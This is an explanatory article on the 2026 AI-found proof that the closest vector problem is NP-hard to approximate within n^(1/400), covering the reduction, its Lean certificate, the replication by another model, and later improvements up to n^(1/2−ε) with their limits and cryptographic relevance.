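The roots of such an equation need not be polynomials. For example, no polynomial satisfies Y² + Y + X = 0, just as no fraction is a square root of 2. The proof allows for such roots by working in a larger system of functions, where every such equation has all its roots, and shows that even the non-polynomial roots have the right bits at the anchors.

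#### The roots have the right bits

A root α has the bit β at an anchor a if α − β vanishes there. The proof measures this with a valuation, which for ordinary fractions counts how many times X − a divides them. For example, at the anchor 0, X² has valuation 2 and (1 + X)/X has valuation −1. A negative valuation means the function blows up at the anchor.

The shifted power sums are polynomials, so they have no poles. This does not prove that each root has no poles, because poles in different roots can cancel in the sums. Suppose a clause table stands for "x₁ is false" and records the values of the two polynomials 1 and 1 + X. Both have the bit 1 at the anchor 0, so both are wrong. Their quotients are 1/X and 1/X + 1. The quotients add up to 1, and so do their squares, because the terms with poles cancel. Their cubes add up to 1/X² + 1/X + 1, which does have a pole.

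Two wrong roots have passed two tests and failed the next. With more roots the cancellation can last longer, but it eventually fails. The companion text shows that if any quotient had a negative valuation, a high enough power of it would be too large for the other roots to cancel. This is why the reduction uses so many power sums.

Roots that are not polynomials raise another complication, because their value at the anchor can depend on how we extend the valuation to the larger system of functions. At X = 0, the equation Y² + Y + X = 0 becomes Y² + Y = 0, so a root of the original equation could have the value 0 or 1 there. The proof fixes one extension for each variable and uses it in every clause that contains the variable.

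#### One root satisfies every clause

The global table has an odd number of ones in each row, so its equation has an odd number of roots and therefore at least one.

Next, the proof compares the global table with the tables of a single clause. Together they add up to zero in every position, so the power sums of all their roots are zero. Roots that occur an even number of times cancel out, so the power sums of any roots that occur an odd number of times must also be zero. This is impossible for distinct roots when there are more power sums than roots, so every root occurs an even number of times in total. A root of the global table occurs once there, so it must also occur in at least one of the clause's tables.

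For each clause, any root α of the global table lies in a table that represents one way of satisfying that clause, and the shifted power sums show that α has the corresponding bits at the anchors. The tables for two clauses cannot give a shared variable different bits. If one gave it 0 and the other gave it 1, α and α − 1 would both vanish at the variable's anchor, which is impossible because they differ by 1. The bits therefore form a single assignment that satisfies every clause.

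### Where the exponent 1/200 comes from

The published proof expresses all its sizes as powers of N, which is the size of the formula plus a constant that keeps N above 100:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Cutoff for the number of values in a good row | N^4 |
| Number of power sums | N^30 |
| Number of field elements, q | about N^200 |
| Number of unknown bits, M | at most 40N^401 |

The last line follows from the size and number of the tables. Each table has nearly q rows and q columns, or roughly N^400 positions, and the number of tables is at most a constant times N. Multiplying the two gives the exponent 401.

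The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. R is at most about N · q, since there are fewer than N clauses and fewer than q rows. If a solution has 4N² · R ones, that is at most about 4N³ · q, so in any one table at most about 4N³ · q / N⁴ = 4q/N rows can have more than N⁴ ones. When N is at least 100, this is no more than about 4% of q. The companion text uses a limit of q/20, which leaves some room for rounding. The remaining rows are enough to reconstruct the roots, so the formula is satisfiable.

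The reduction separates R ones from about 4N² · R ones. Since M is about N^401, N² is about M^(2/401). The gap appears in the proof as M^(1/200), and the small difference between the exponents is within the rounding.

The other parameters have to be large enough for the reconstruction to work. For one clause, the global table and at most seven clause tables together have at most 8N^4 roots, so N^30 power sums are more than enough for the comparison by parity. The field must also provide more good rows than the degrees of the polynomials involved. According to *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε)*, the published reconstruction needs on the order of 2 · m · N^8 · N^30 rows, which is at most 2N^39. A field of N^200 elements is much larger than necessary, and later papers raised the exponent.

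At these sizes, the reduction can still list all field elements, write out the equations and solve them by elimination in polynomial time. The polynomial that defines the field's multiplication has a degree of only about 200 · log₂ N, so a deterministic search can find it in polynomial time.

### From equations to a code

Converting to a nearest codeword problem changes only how we describe the solutions. For example, the equations x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₂ + x₃ = 1 in parity arithmetic have two solutions, 110 and 001. If we replace both right-hand sides with 0, the solutions are 000 and 111, which form a binary linear code.

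The original equations have two solutions, 110 + 000 = 110 and 110 + 111 = 001. The number of ones in each solution is the Hamming distance between 110 and the codeword added to it. The solution 110 has two ones because 000 differs from 110 in two positions, and the solution 001 has one because 111 differs from 110 in one position. Finding the solution with the fewest ones is therefore the same as finding the codeword nearest to 110.

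The reduction then turns the large system into a nearest codeword problem. Elimination finds a solution, usually one with many ones, which becomes the received word. The code consists of the solutions to the same equations with zeros on the right. The distance from the received word to the code equals the smallest number of ones in any solution to the original system, so the nearest codeword problem has the same gap of n^(1/200), where n = M is the word length. The original equations are already an instance of syndrome decoding with the same gap.

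An unsatisfiable formula may also lead to equations with no solution. Elimination detects this, and the reduction then produces a fixed "no" instance. For lattices, the preprint uses the one-dimensional lattice of even integers, with target 1 and radius 1/2. The target is at distance 1 from the lattice, which is too far. A satisfiable formula never leads to this case, since its equations have the intended solution.

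### From the code to a lattice

The lattice consists of all lists of whole numbers that become codewords when we replace each even number by 0 and each odd number by 1. For the code {000, 111}, these are the triples whose numbers are all even or all odd, such as (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 4) and (3, −1, 1). The vectors (1, 1, 1), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) form a basis.

The received word becomes the target, which here is the point (1, 1, 0). Its distance from a lattice point depends on the parities:

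| Codeword | Parity of the lattice points | Hamming distance from 110 | A nearest lattice point of this kind | Squared distance from (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | all even | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 111 | all odd | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

An all-even triple has the wrong parity in the first two coordinates, so it differs from the target by at least 1 in each, and its squared distance is at least 1 + 1 = 2. An all-odd triple has the wrong parity only in the last coordinate, so its squared distance is at least 1. Some lattice point attains each of these bounds.

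The same reasoning works for every binary linear code. Each position where the received word differs from a codeword contributes at least 1 to the squared distance, and the other positions can contribute 0. The squared distance from the target to the lattice therefore equals the Hamming distance from the received word to the code. The lattice also has the same n as the code, because its basis has one vector for each position of the word.

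Taking the square root halves the exponent of the gap, from 1/200 for the code to 1/400 for the lattice.

The reduction also needs a radius r, which it has to write down exactly. Since √R is usually not a whole number, OpenAI sets r to √R rounded up to the next whole number, so r² is at most 4R. If the formula is satisfiable, the target is at most √R from the lattice and so within r. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the squared distance is more than 4 · n^(1/200) · R, which is at least n^(1/200) · r², so the target is more than n^(1/400) · r away, as the theorem requires.

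## How was the proof found, and how has it been checked?

OpenAI tests its models on open research problems during development, and an internal version of Astra produced the ten results of 1 August. OpenAI says the model found the mathematical arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. The company argues that claiming human authorship would misrepresent where the proofs came from, but it takes responsibility for their correctness.

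Few details of the process are public. OpenAI designed Astra for long tasks in which several agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that the data files accompanying the Lean proofs list the model, a software framework called Codex and one week of elapsed time. These files describe the Lean work, so the week may not include the original search. Outsiders could not try the model until September, when OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

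OpenAI did not publish its prompts with the results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked for them on the day of the release, and the hosts of Security Cryptography Whatever also noted that nobody outside the company knew what it had asked the model. The prompt matters for the closest vector problem because a model told to prove hardness using error-correcting codes has much less left to find than one given only the name of the problem.

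There is also no list of the problems on which Astra failed. In a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI research scientist Noam Brown wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, and had not spent much on each attempt.

### What the $2,000 covers

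The figure of about $2,000 covers all ten results, an average of about $200 each. OpenAI gave it as the cost of the "total number of tokens" needed to find the solutions. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Willison took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but SiliconANGLE and Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* both report it as the total, which fits OpenAI's wording.

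Scientific American describes a change that OpenAI made to its page in August, but it concerned a different sentence. The first version said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI changed this after specialists objected that it ignored recent work on some of the problems. The later version, which Human Progress quotes, says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The original claim was fair for the closest vector problem, because nobody had improved the unconditional factor since 2003.

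OpenAI estimated the $2,000 by pricing Astra's tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, because Astra had no public price. The figure leaves out Astra's training and the human work, as noze points out. It also covers only finding the solutions, so it apparently excludes the manuscripts, the Lean proofs and the problems that Astra failed to solve. If OpenAI had tried a hundred problems at the same average cost, for example, the whole search would have cost $20,000, or $2,000 for each success.

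### The model's account of the search

OpenAI also released an account of how each proof was found. The chapter on the closest vector problem begins with approaches that failed. One translated each clause of the formula into a penalty that pushes the target away from the lattice. It failed because a lattice point can use any whole numbers as multipliers, not just 0 and 1, and some choices offset the penalty for a violated clause. Another started from projection games, but the available ones either had too small a gap or depended on the hardness that the proof was meant to establish.

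The search then took a long detour through what OpenAI calls signed histograms. These already recorded an assignment as the values of a polynomial over a finite field, as the published proof does, but with three differences:

- The field had a large prime number of elements, so 1 + 1 was 2 and not 0.
- Each entry in the table was a whole number that could be negative, where the published proof has only zeros and ones.
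- The table recorded the polynomial's values at four points at a time. For a field with q elements, that takes up to about q⁸ entries, compared with about q² in each table of the published proof.

Negative entries can cancel positive ones, so a short vector might satisfy the equations without encoding any assignment. Ruling this out took four coordinates and advanced algebraic geometry. According to the narration, this approach also gives a complete proof. The published proof is simpler because it works with parity from the start, which makes cancellation part of the encoding.

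The narration is a reconstruction after the fact. OpenAI has kept the original chains of thought private, so nobody outside the company can tell how many failed attempts the narration leaves out or whether the steps came in this order.

The narration's usefulness to specialists probably varies by chapter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen (2026) called the narration for a problem he had worked on for years "interesting but opaque". It went straight from the problem statement to the decisive idea without explaining why anyone would try it. The chapter on the closest vector problem motivates its proof better, because the failed attempts show why the proof needs to control cancellation.

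### What the Lean certificate guarantees

A computer can completely check a proof written in Lean. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small core program, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If the kernel accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms, and a reader no longer has to trust Astra or follow the algebra.

Two shortcuts could undermine this guarantee, and both are easy to look for. An author can add an extra axiom, which amounts to assuming part of what needs proof. An author can also write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will provisionally accept everything that depends on it. noze found neither in the ten main files, nor any use of a command that hands part of the checking to a larger and less trustworthy program. The data files list only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical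 library:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that is not empty.
- When objects are grouped into classes, related objects give the same class.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three without comment.

The repository's main files contain no "sorry", but the word does occur in a separate folder of challenge files, although Quartz (2026) reported that the whole repository has none. Each challenge file states a theorem and leaves the proof blank, so that a program called Comparator can test whether the submitted proof establishes that statement. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program can run a second, separately written kernel in addition to the built-in one. Running both makes it less likely that an error in one kernel would let a false proof through.

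The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. That takes a reader who understands both Lean and the subject, but the reader can skip the proof. In an online discussion of AI-written Lean proofs (Vergo and Rute, 2025), Jason Rute praised a template that separates the statement from the proof, because a referee then needs to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. OpenAI's repository makes this fairly easy. It lists twelve main statements with their names and files, which a reader can compare with the paper instead of verifying 249 pages.

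### What to look for in the CVP statement

Weisstein gives the intended theorem in ordinary mathematical language. A formal version could differ from it in several places.

Running time is the most delicate part of the formal statement, because in Lean a function can exist whether or not anyone can compute it quickly. Suppose the formal theorem required only some function that sends satisfiable formulas to nearby targets and unsatisfiable ones to distant targets. A function could meet this requirement by using the lattice of even integers with radius 1/2 and sending every satisfiable formula to the target 0 and every unsatisfiable one to the target 1. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, but the proof would show nothing about hardness, because computing this function means solving 3SAT. The formal statement must therefore define computation and require the reduction to run in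 polynomial time.

The statement also has to use n for the dimension of the lattice. If n were the size N of the formula, the statement would look the same but be much weaker, because a gap of N^(1/400) in a lattice of dimension about N^401 is only about the 160,000th root of the dimension.

According to noze, OpenAI marked the formal statements as "agent-reviewed" at the time of release, meaning that AI agents had compared them with the paper, but the files recorded no human review. By contrast, nine mathematicians checked the earlier proof from May, in which an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at unit distance. They published a companion paper with that proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts.

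### Human readers after the release

Some specialists received parts of the August paper early. Yuen was sent a write-up of the result in his field a couple of days before publication but had no time to read it. For the closest vector problem, the human reading on record came after publication, when Peikert read the proof and explained its main steps on the podcast. He raised no doubts about its correctness.

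Other researchers soon had to understand the argument in detail to improve it, as in the preprint that reached exponents just below 1/8. Song treats Astra's theorem as the previous record, and his own theorem implies it because his covers a larger factor. So the hardness result does not depend only on OpenAI's formal statement, which could turn out to be flawed.

The objections that Scientific American collected concern two other chapters. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his but presents it as new. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that the group theory result combines ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI told the magazine that it planned small updates to the paper. These complaints are about credit rather than correctness, but they affect how much of the work can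 be considered original. The chapter on the closest vector problem has a stronger claim to originality than those two.

### How original the proof is

Peikert called the proof elegant and said it was unlike anything he had seen. He asked researchers who work on the complexity of codes and on codes built from polynomials, and they had seen a few things that faintly resembled it, but nothing close.

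The ingredients are standard, and he said that the proof is "not alien math". Reed–Solomon codes date from 1960, and theorists have used them in hardness proofs for decades. The new part, which surprised him, is the direct route from the formula to a code. In previous AI results in his field, he said, a model had skilfully combined known pieces that were, in effect, already lined up. This was the first AI result that he could confidently call original from his own knowledge.

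This is the opinion of one expert and the colleagues he asked, and a closer precedent may still turn up, as happened with sphere packing. But Peikert knows the literature on lattices very well, and he asked the people most likely to recognise the method. His judgement also fits the history, since the main earlier attempts to reach a fixed power of n relied on unproved conjectures.

Peikert also said that if someone had asked him the day before the result whether the problem is NP-hard within a tiny power of n, he would have answered "probably not". This may help explain why the old factor stood for 23 years, since people rarely spend years trying to prove something they believe is false.

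### Could another model have done it?

Within about a day of the release, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to obtain proofs of five of the ten results, including the one on the closest vector problem. Fable was already available to the public, and Alpöge had earlier used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. In posts that thezvi quotes, he wrote that Fable worked autonomously, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and that he had taken care to prevent any leak of information.

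Fable was already public when OpenAI released the results, so it cannot simply have reproduced the proof from its training data. Its argument also seems to be different, since Alpöge thought that Ehrhart's volume conjecture was the only one of the five where the two models had found essentially the same proof. If so, there are at least two different proofs that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a fixed power of n. A second proof would support the theorem and suggest that it was easier to reach than its long history implied.

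The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, concluded that Astra may be only a modest advance on earlier models. He suggested that OpenAI's real achievement might have been finding out which open problems this kind of search could solve. He also complained that the company had published "a numerator without a denominator", meaning ten successes out of an unknown number of attempts. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician quoted by thezvi, also suspected that Astra was not a major advance over Sol and that Sol could have solved some of the ten problems.

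Five out of ten is hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose the ten problems after Astra had solved them. Suppose two equally good models each solve any of twenty problems in half of their attempts. The first model tries all twenty once and solves ten. The second then tries only those ten and solves about five. The same ten-to-five score would result if Astra solved these problems every time and Fable only half the time. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to give both models the same list of open problems, with the same budget, before anyone knew which ones could be solved. OpenAI reported no such comparison, even with its own earlier model.

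Fable also had an advantage that Astra lacked, since Alpöge knew that all ten problems had solutions. Even if the prompt contained no hint about the method, he could avoid thousands of other open problems on which the effort would have been wasted, and he had good reason to keep trying after failed attempts.

For the closest vector problem, it would also have helped to know which answer to try to prove. Before August, a researcher could reasonably have looked for a fast algorithm with a factor of n^(1/400) instead of a proof that none exists unless P = NP. Peikert's own guess would have led them in the wrong direction. Alpöge did not publish his prompt with the posts, so it is unclear whether Fable had to work out the right direction for itself. If the prompt asked for a proof of hardness within a fixed power of n, Fable was told the part of the result that experts found most surprising.

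What a prompt says about a problem's status can also greatly affect a model's chance of solving it, even when the mathematical question stays the same. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on problems posed by Erdős, found that it made little progress if they told it that the answer was unknown. According to Quanta Magazine, they got better results by describing the problem as easier than it was. This is an informal observation about an older model.

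Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, compares the case to computer security. Once one model has found a flaw in a program, a weaker model can often find it too if someone points it at the right few lines, but finding the flaw without that help is harder. He thinks Astra may have a similar advantage in mathematics, but that outsiders do not have enough information to know. He also argues that OpenAI should have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget.

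About a month before the release, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on quantum parallel repetition, another of the five results that Fable later proved, and the model made little progress. This suggests that the ability to solve such problems was fairly new in the summer of 2026. The replication shows that Astra was not the only model that had it. Anyone with access to Fable could have asked it about the closest vector problem before August, but OpenAI was the first to publish a proof.

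## How far has the factor been raised, and where must it stop?

By 11 August 2026, ten days after OpenAI's release, others had raised the exponent for CVP from 1/400 to any value below 1/2. It probably cannot go much higher, because if CVP were NP-hard to approximate within a factor of about √n, NP would equal coNP, which few theorists expect.

### The improvements of August 2026

The first improvement used the same proof with better-chosen numbers. Peikert said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he had asked a model to improve n^(1/400) and got n^(1/28) this way. He was struck that Astra had apparently not tried this. OpenAI updated its chapter on 6 August but left the factor at n^(1/400).

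The next results went up to the exponent 1/8. Hair and Sahai cite one of them, a preprint by Zongmin Liu posted on the repository Zenodo in August. Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε)* reaches every exponent below 1/8, and every exponent below 1/4 for codes.

Peikert then credited a factor of n^(1/2−ε), for every fixed ε above zero, to someone who posts on Twitter as Mira and whose identity he did not know. The episode came out on 26 August, but in it he called the day before OpenAI's release "last Friday", which would date the conversation, and so Mira's claim, to the first week of August.

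Song's paper, which reaches the same factor, is dated 7 August on its title page. The Cryptology ePrint Archive received it on 11 August and a revision on 26 August. The paper proves that, for every fixed ε > 0, CVP is NP-hard to approximate within n^(1/2−ε), and the nearest codeword problem and syndrome decoding are NP-hard to approximate within n^(1−ε). The podcast's notes link to this paper but to nothing by Mira. Mira's claim may well have come first, but the dates do not show whether the two proofs are related.

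The order of posting is misleading, because Song's weaker preprint appeared on a different server on 12 August, a day after the archive had received the stronger paper. The table therefore follows the size of the factor:

| Who | Date in 2026 | Factor for CVP | Its value at n = 1,000,000 | Factor for binary codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 August | n^(1/400) | 1.035 | n^(1/200) |
| Peikert, with a model | early August | n^(1/28) | 1.64 | not given |
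| Liu | August | exponents up to 1/8 | up to 5.6 | not given |
| Song, weaker preprint | submitted 11 August | n^(1/8−ε) | below 5.6 | n^(1/4−ε) |
| Mira | early August | n^(1/2−ε) | 871 for ε = 0.01 | not given |
| Song, stronger paper | received 11 August | n^(1/2−ε) | 871 for ε = 0.01 | n^(1−ε) |

For comparison, √n is 1,000 at this dimension.

Peikert attributed the whole sequence, through Mira's claim, to people prompting AI models. Song's abstract does not mention AI. OpenAI's Lean certificate covers only the original factor, and none of the improvements appears to have a formal proof. Gao has examined Song's argument in the most detail. His exposition of 28 October, written with help from GPT-6 Astra, reproves the theorem more generally, for codes over any fixed finite field, with the same exponents.

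### Every exponent below 1/2, but not 1/2 itself

Song's theorem is really a family of theorems, one for each fixed ε. With ε = 0.1 it gives hardness within n^0.4, and with ε = 0.01 within n^0.49. Each choice has its own reduction, and the lattices grow quickly as the exponent approaches 1/2. Gao worked out their dimensions for a formula with k variables and clauses in total, along with those of his own more economical version:

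| Exponent for CVP | Dimension in Song's reduction | Dimension in Gao's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about k^42 | below k^27 |
| 0.375 | about k^146 | below k^92 |
| 0.45 | about k^842 | below k^464 |

OpenAI's reduction needed a lattice whose size was roughly the 401st power of the formula's size to reach an exponent of 1/400. Song gets a much larger exponent from a much smaller lattice.

If ε shrank as the formula grew, the power of k would keep rising and the reduction would no longer run in polynomial time. This is why the theorem does not cover a factor such as √n / log n, which eventually exceeds n^(1/2−ε) for every fixed ε.

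### How to prove that a target is far away

In an NP problem every "yes" answer has a short certificate, and in a coNP problem every "no" answer has one. For 3SAT, no known type of short certificate works for every unsatisfiable formula, and a list of all the failed assignments would be far too long. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class.

For GapCVP, a certificate that the target is far from the lattice has to show that no lattice point is close. Nobody knows how to do that with a factor of 1.01, but it is possible with a factor around √n.

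Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser found the first method in 1998, a conversation between a checker with limited computing power and a prover with unlimited power. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose between a lattice point and a lattice point shifted by the target. It then moves the chosen point in a random direction by a random distance, up to a fixed radius. The prover sees only the resulting point and has to say how the coin fell.

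If the target is more than twice the radius from the lattice, the two kinds of point never overlap, and the prover can always answer correctly. The two kinds are nearly indistinguishable if the target is very close to the lattice, so the prover has to guess, and after enough rounds its wrong answers show that it is guessing.

The square root comes from how balls overlap in high dimensions. Two balls of radius 1 overlap substantially only if their centres are within about 1/√n of each other. At n = 1,000,000, balls whose centres are 0.001 apart share about 62% of their volume, but at a distance of 0.01 they share less than a millionth. The protocol can therefore distinguish a target at distance 0.001 from one at distance 2, a ratio of 2√n. By accepting a smaller overlap and playing more rounds, Goldreich and Goldwasser reduced the factor to about √(n/log n). *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial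 Time* (2022) extends their protocol to constant factors, but its checker needs exponential time.

In 2005, Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed that a written certificate can replace the conversation with secret coin tosses when the factor is a constant times √n. The certificate uses the dual lattice, the set of vectors whose dot product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Each dual vector w gives a wave, cos(2π⟨w, t⟩), where ⟨w, t⟩ is the dot product of w with the point t. The wave equals 1 at every lattice point.

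For example, the dual lattice of the even integers contains 1/2, because half of any even integer is a whole number. The wave for 1/2 is cos(πt), which is 1 at every even integer and −1 at every odd one. A checker who computes −1 for the target 1 knows that no even integer is close to it, because the wave cannot drop from 1 to −1 over a short distance.

In n dimensions the certificate is a long list of dual vectors, and the checker averages their waves at the target. The checker also tests that the vectors are not too long overall, because long vectors give rapid waves that can be low even next to a lattice point. If the list passes this test and the average is low, the target cannot be near the lattice. Aharonov and Regev showed that a list with a low average exists for every target far enough from the lattice.

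Aharonov and Regev's proof works for a factor of 100√n. The constant hardly mattered when hardness had been proven only for factors far below any fixed power of n. Gao (2026), in *Improving the Constant in the Aharonov–Regev Theorem*, lowered the constant to any value above 2/(π√3), or about 0.368, with assistance from Claude Fable 5. At n = 1,000,000, this lowers the limit from 100,000 to about 368.

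This is less than the 871 in the table of improvements, but the two results do not conflict. The hardness theorem describes how the factor grows with n, and n^0.49 falls below 0.368√n once n exceeds about 3 × 10^43.

### Why NP-hardness should stop there

A deterministic reduction from 3SAT to GapCVP with a factor of √n would imply that NP equals coNP. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, consisting of a list of dual vectors. To check it, a reader would run the reduction on the formula to get a lattice and a target, then use the dual vectors to confirm that the target is far from the lattice. A satisfiable formula always gives a near target, so the formula must be unsatisfiable. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT, every "no" answer to an NP problem would also have a short certificate.

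The limit is conditional on NP ≠ coNP, which nobody has proved. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. But most theorists believe it, since there is no apparent reason why every unsatisfiable formula should have a short refutation. Gao notes that the same conclusion would follow from a reduction that makes several GapCVP queries instead of one, provided that every query satisfies the promise that the target is either near the lattice or far from it.

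The limit applies only to NP-hardness, so the problem may still be hard beyond it. A certificate that a target is far away is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one quickly. The yes-or-no version of integer factoring is also in both NP and coNP, and it has no known fast algorithm for ordinary computers either. Cryptography relies on related problems with factors above √n, where NP-hardness is not expected.

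### A firmer limit for codes

For binary codes, the limit comes from a simple algorithm that approximates the nearest codeword problem within a factor of n. Gaussian elimination detects whether the received word is a codeword. If it isn't, the nearest codeword differs from it in at least one position and no codeword differs in more than n, so any codeword is within a factor of n of the best. Song's factor of n^(1−ε) therefore covers almost the entire range.

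Noga Alon, Rina Panigrahy and Sergey Yekhanin found polynomial-time algorithms that achieve a factor of n/(u · log₂ n), rounded up, for any fixed u, which is slightly better than the trivial factor. Gao points out that NP-hardness within any constant multiple of n/log n would therefore prove P = NP. For codes, the range between n^(1−ε) and n/log n remains open, and Gao asks whether hardness extends to n divided by some fixed power of log n.

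Song's lattices come from codes, so the same algorithm also works on them. It finds a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of about √(n/log n) of the minimum. A reduction that passes through binary codes in this way therefore cannot prove NP-hardness at that factor unless P = NP.

### What remains open for CVP

Song's theorem settles the exponent. CVP is NP-hard to approximate within n^δ for every fixed δ below 1/2, and for δ at or above 1/2 it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. In early August Peikert called the gap completely closed, which is right for exponents. A narrow band of factors just below √n is still open, such as √n divided by a power of log n, because these factors are larger than n^(1/2−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

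Goldreich and Goldwasser's protocol makes the upper end of this band unpromising. NP-hardness at √(n/log n) would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of larger classes built on top of NP. That is a weaker consequence than NP = coNP, but most theorists consider it almost as unlikely. In the rest of the band, below √(n/log n), no one has found either a proof of hardness or a comparable obstacle.

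It is also not known how small the constant in front of √n can be. Gao showed that the kind of check he used, which tests the average wave and how it changes around the target, cannot bring the constant below about 0.135.

The square root also appears in other norms. Peikert (2008), in *Limits on the Hardness of Lattice Problems in L(P) Norms*, showed that approximating CVP within a constant times √n is in coNP for every finite p above 2. For p = ∞, the factor is slightly larger, about √(n log n).

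Song's factor also holds for some lattices with much more structure. Martin (2026), in *NP-hardness of ideal lattice problems*, gives a reduction from general lattices to ideal lattices. Ideal lattices come from number systems and need only about 2n whole numbers to describe, instead of n². The reduction preserves the dimension, so CVP on these lattices is also NP-hard within n^(1/2−ε). But it does not let the user choose the number system, so the result does not cover the particular systems that cryptographers prefer.

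For SVP, the gap is still wide. In an August preprint, *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026), Wan proved hardness for every constant factor. *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* (2026), from November, still cites this as the known result for ordinary distances. Aharonov and Regev's limit applies to SVP too, so NP-hardness is undecided for factors between a constant and roughly √n.

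Hair and Sahai adapted OpenAI's encoding to SVP in ℓₚ norms with p above 2, using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that found a first proof within a few hours. Their factor can be n raised to any exponent below 1/12 for p = 3 and below 1/8 for p = 4. But the exponent shrinks to zero as p approaches 2, so their theorem gives no fixed power of n for ordinary Euclidean distance, where p = 2.

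## Does the theorem make lattice-based encryption safer?

The theorem hardly makes lattice-based encryption safer. It doesn't break any scheme or prove one secure. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert said of CVP that "crypto is not in this regime at all" and called the theorem purely a result in complexity theory. He said it adds a little confidence in the lattice problems behind encryption, but called this "kind of a vibes thing" with no formal basis. Peikert appears to be the only lattice cryptographer who has publicly assessed the theorem in detail.

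A security proof for lattice-based encryption would have to cover larger approximation factors than the theorem does, start from a different lattice problem, and apply to random instances.

### Encryption needs larger factors

Peikert put the approximation factors that matter for encryption at about n, n^1.5 or n². Lattice-based encryption relies on the conjecture, stated in *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one* (2026), that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized or quantum one, approximates SVP and similar problems within polynomial factors. This is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

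Hardness at a small factor does not imply hardness at these larger ones, and the theorem and its improvements all lie at the small end of the scale:

| Factor | Value at n = 1,000 | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/400) | 1.017 | CVP is NP-hard (OpenAI) |
| n^0.49 | 29.5 | CVP is NP-hard (Song) |
| √n | 31.6 | NP-hardness around here would imply NP = coNP |
| n | 1,000 | low end of the range for encryption |
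| n² | 1,000,000 | high end of Peikert's range |
| 2^(n/2) | 3.3 × 10^150 | Babai's fast algorithm achieves this |

A fast algorithm with a factor of n would undermine lattice-based encryption without contradicting the theorem or P ≠ NP. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a factor of about n^4.5. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, explained that this would not quite break the main lattice schemes, but that a further polynomial improvement in the factor might. Chen's algorithm contained an error, but even if it had been correct, the theorem of August 2026 would still be true, because n^4.5 is far above √n.

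Better hardness proofs are unlikely to close this gap, given the limit near √n. Wan concludes that NP-hardness probably cannot be proved for the factors that cryptography uses, and gives an example of a problem that seems hard without being NP-hard. A theorem by Hermann Minkowski guarantees that every lattice has a nonzero vector below a certain length, which depends only on the lattice's dimension and volume. Finding such a vector appears to be difficult, but because one always exists, the question of whether it exists cannot encode whether a formula is satisfiable.

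### A hard closest vector problem does not make shortest vectors hard

The security guarantees for lattice-based encryption depend on the hardness of the shortest vector problem (SVP) and related problems. The closest vector problem (CVP) is at least as hard as SVP, so a proof that CVP is hard does not show that SVP is hard.

Goldreich, Micciancio, Safra and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed in 1999 how to solve SVP with a CVP solver. The solver can't just look for the lattice point nearest to the origin, because it would return the origin itself. Their method instead doubles one basis vector b, which leaves only the lattice points that use b an even number of times, and then uses the solver to find the point of this sublattice nearest to b. The difference between b and that point uses b an odd number of times, so it cannot be zero.

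The method does this for each basis vector in turn and keeps the shortest difference. This finds a shortest vector because every shortest vector uses at least one basis vector an odd number of times. If it used them all an even number of times, half of it would be a shorter lattice vector. For the basis (3, 0) and (1, 2), doubling (3, 0) gives the difference (2, −2), of length 2.83. Doubling (1, 2) gives the difference (1, 2), of length 2.24, which is a shortest vector.

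CVP is NP-hard even to approximate on the lattices that OpenAI's proof constructs, but SVP is easy on them. Whether a vector belongs to one of these lattices depends only on which of its entries are odd, so every such lattice contains (2, 0, …, 0). The shortest nonzero vector therefore has length at most 2. Any nonzero vector shorter than 2 has at most three nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, and a computer can check all such vectors in about n³ steps.

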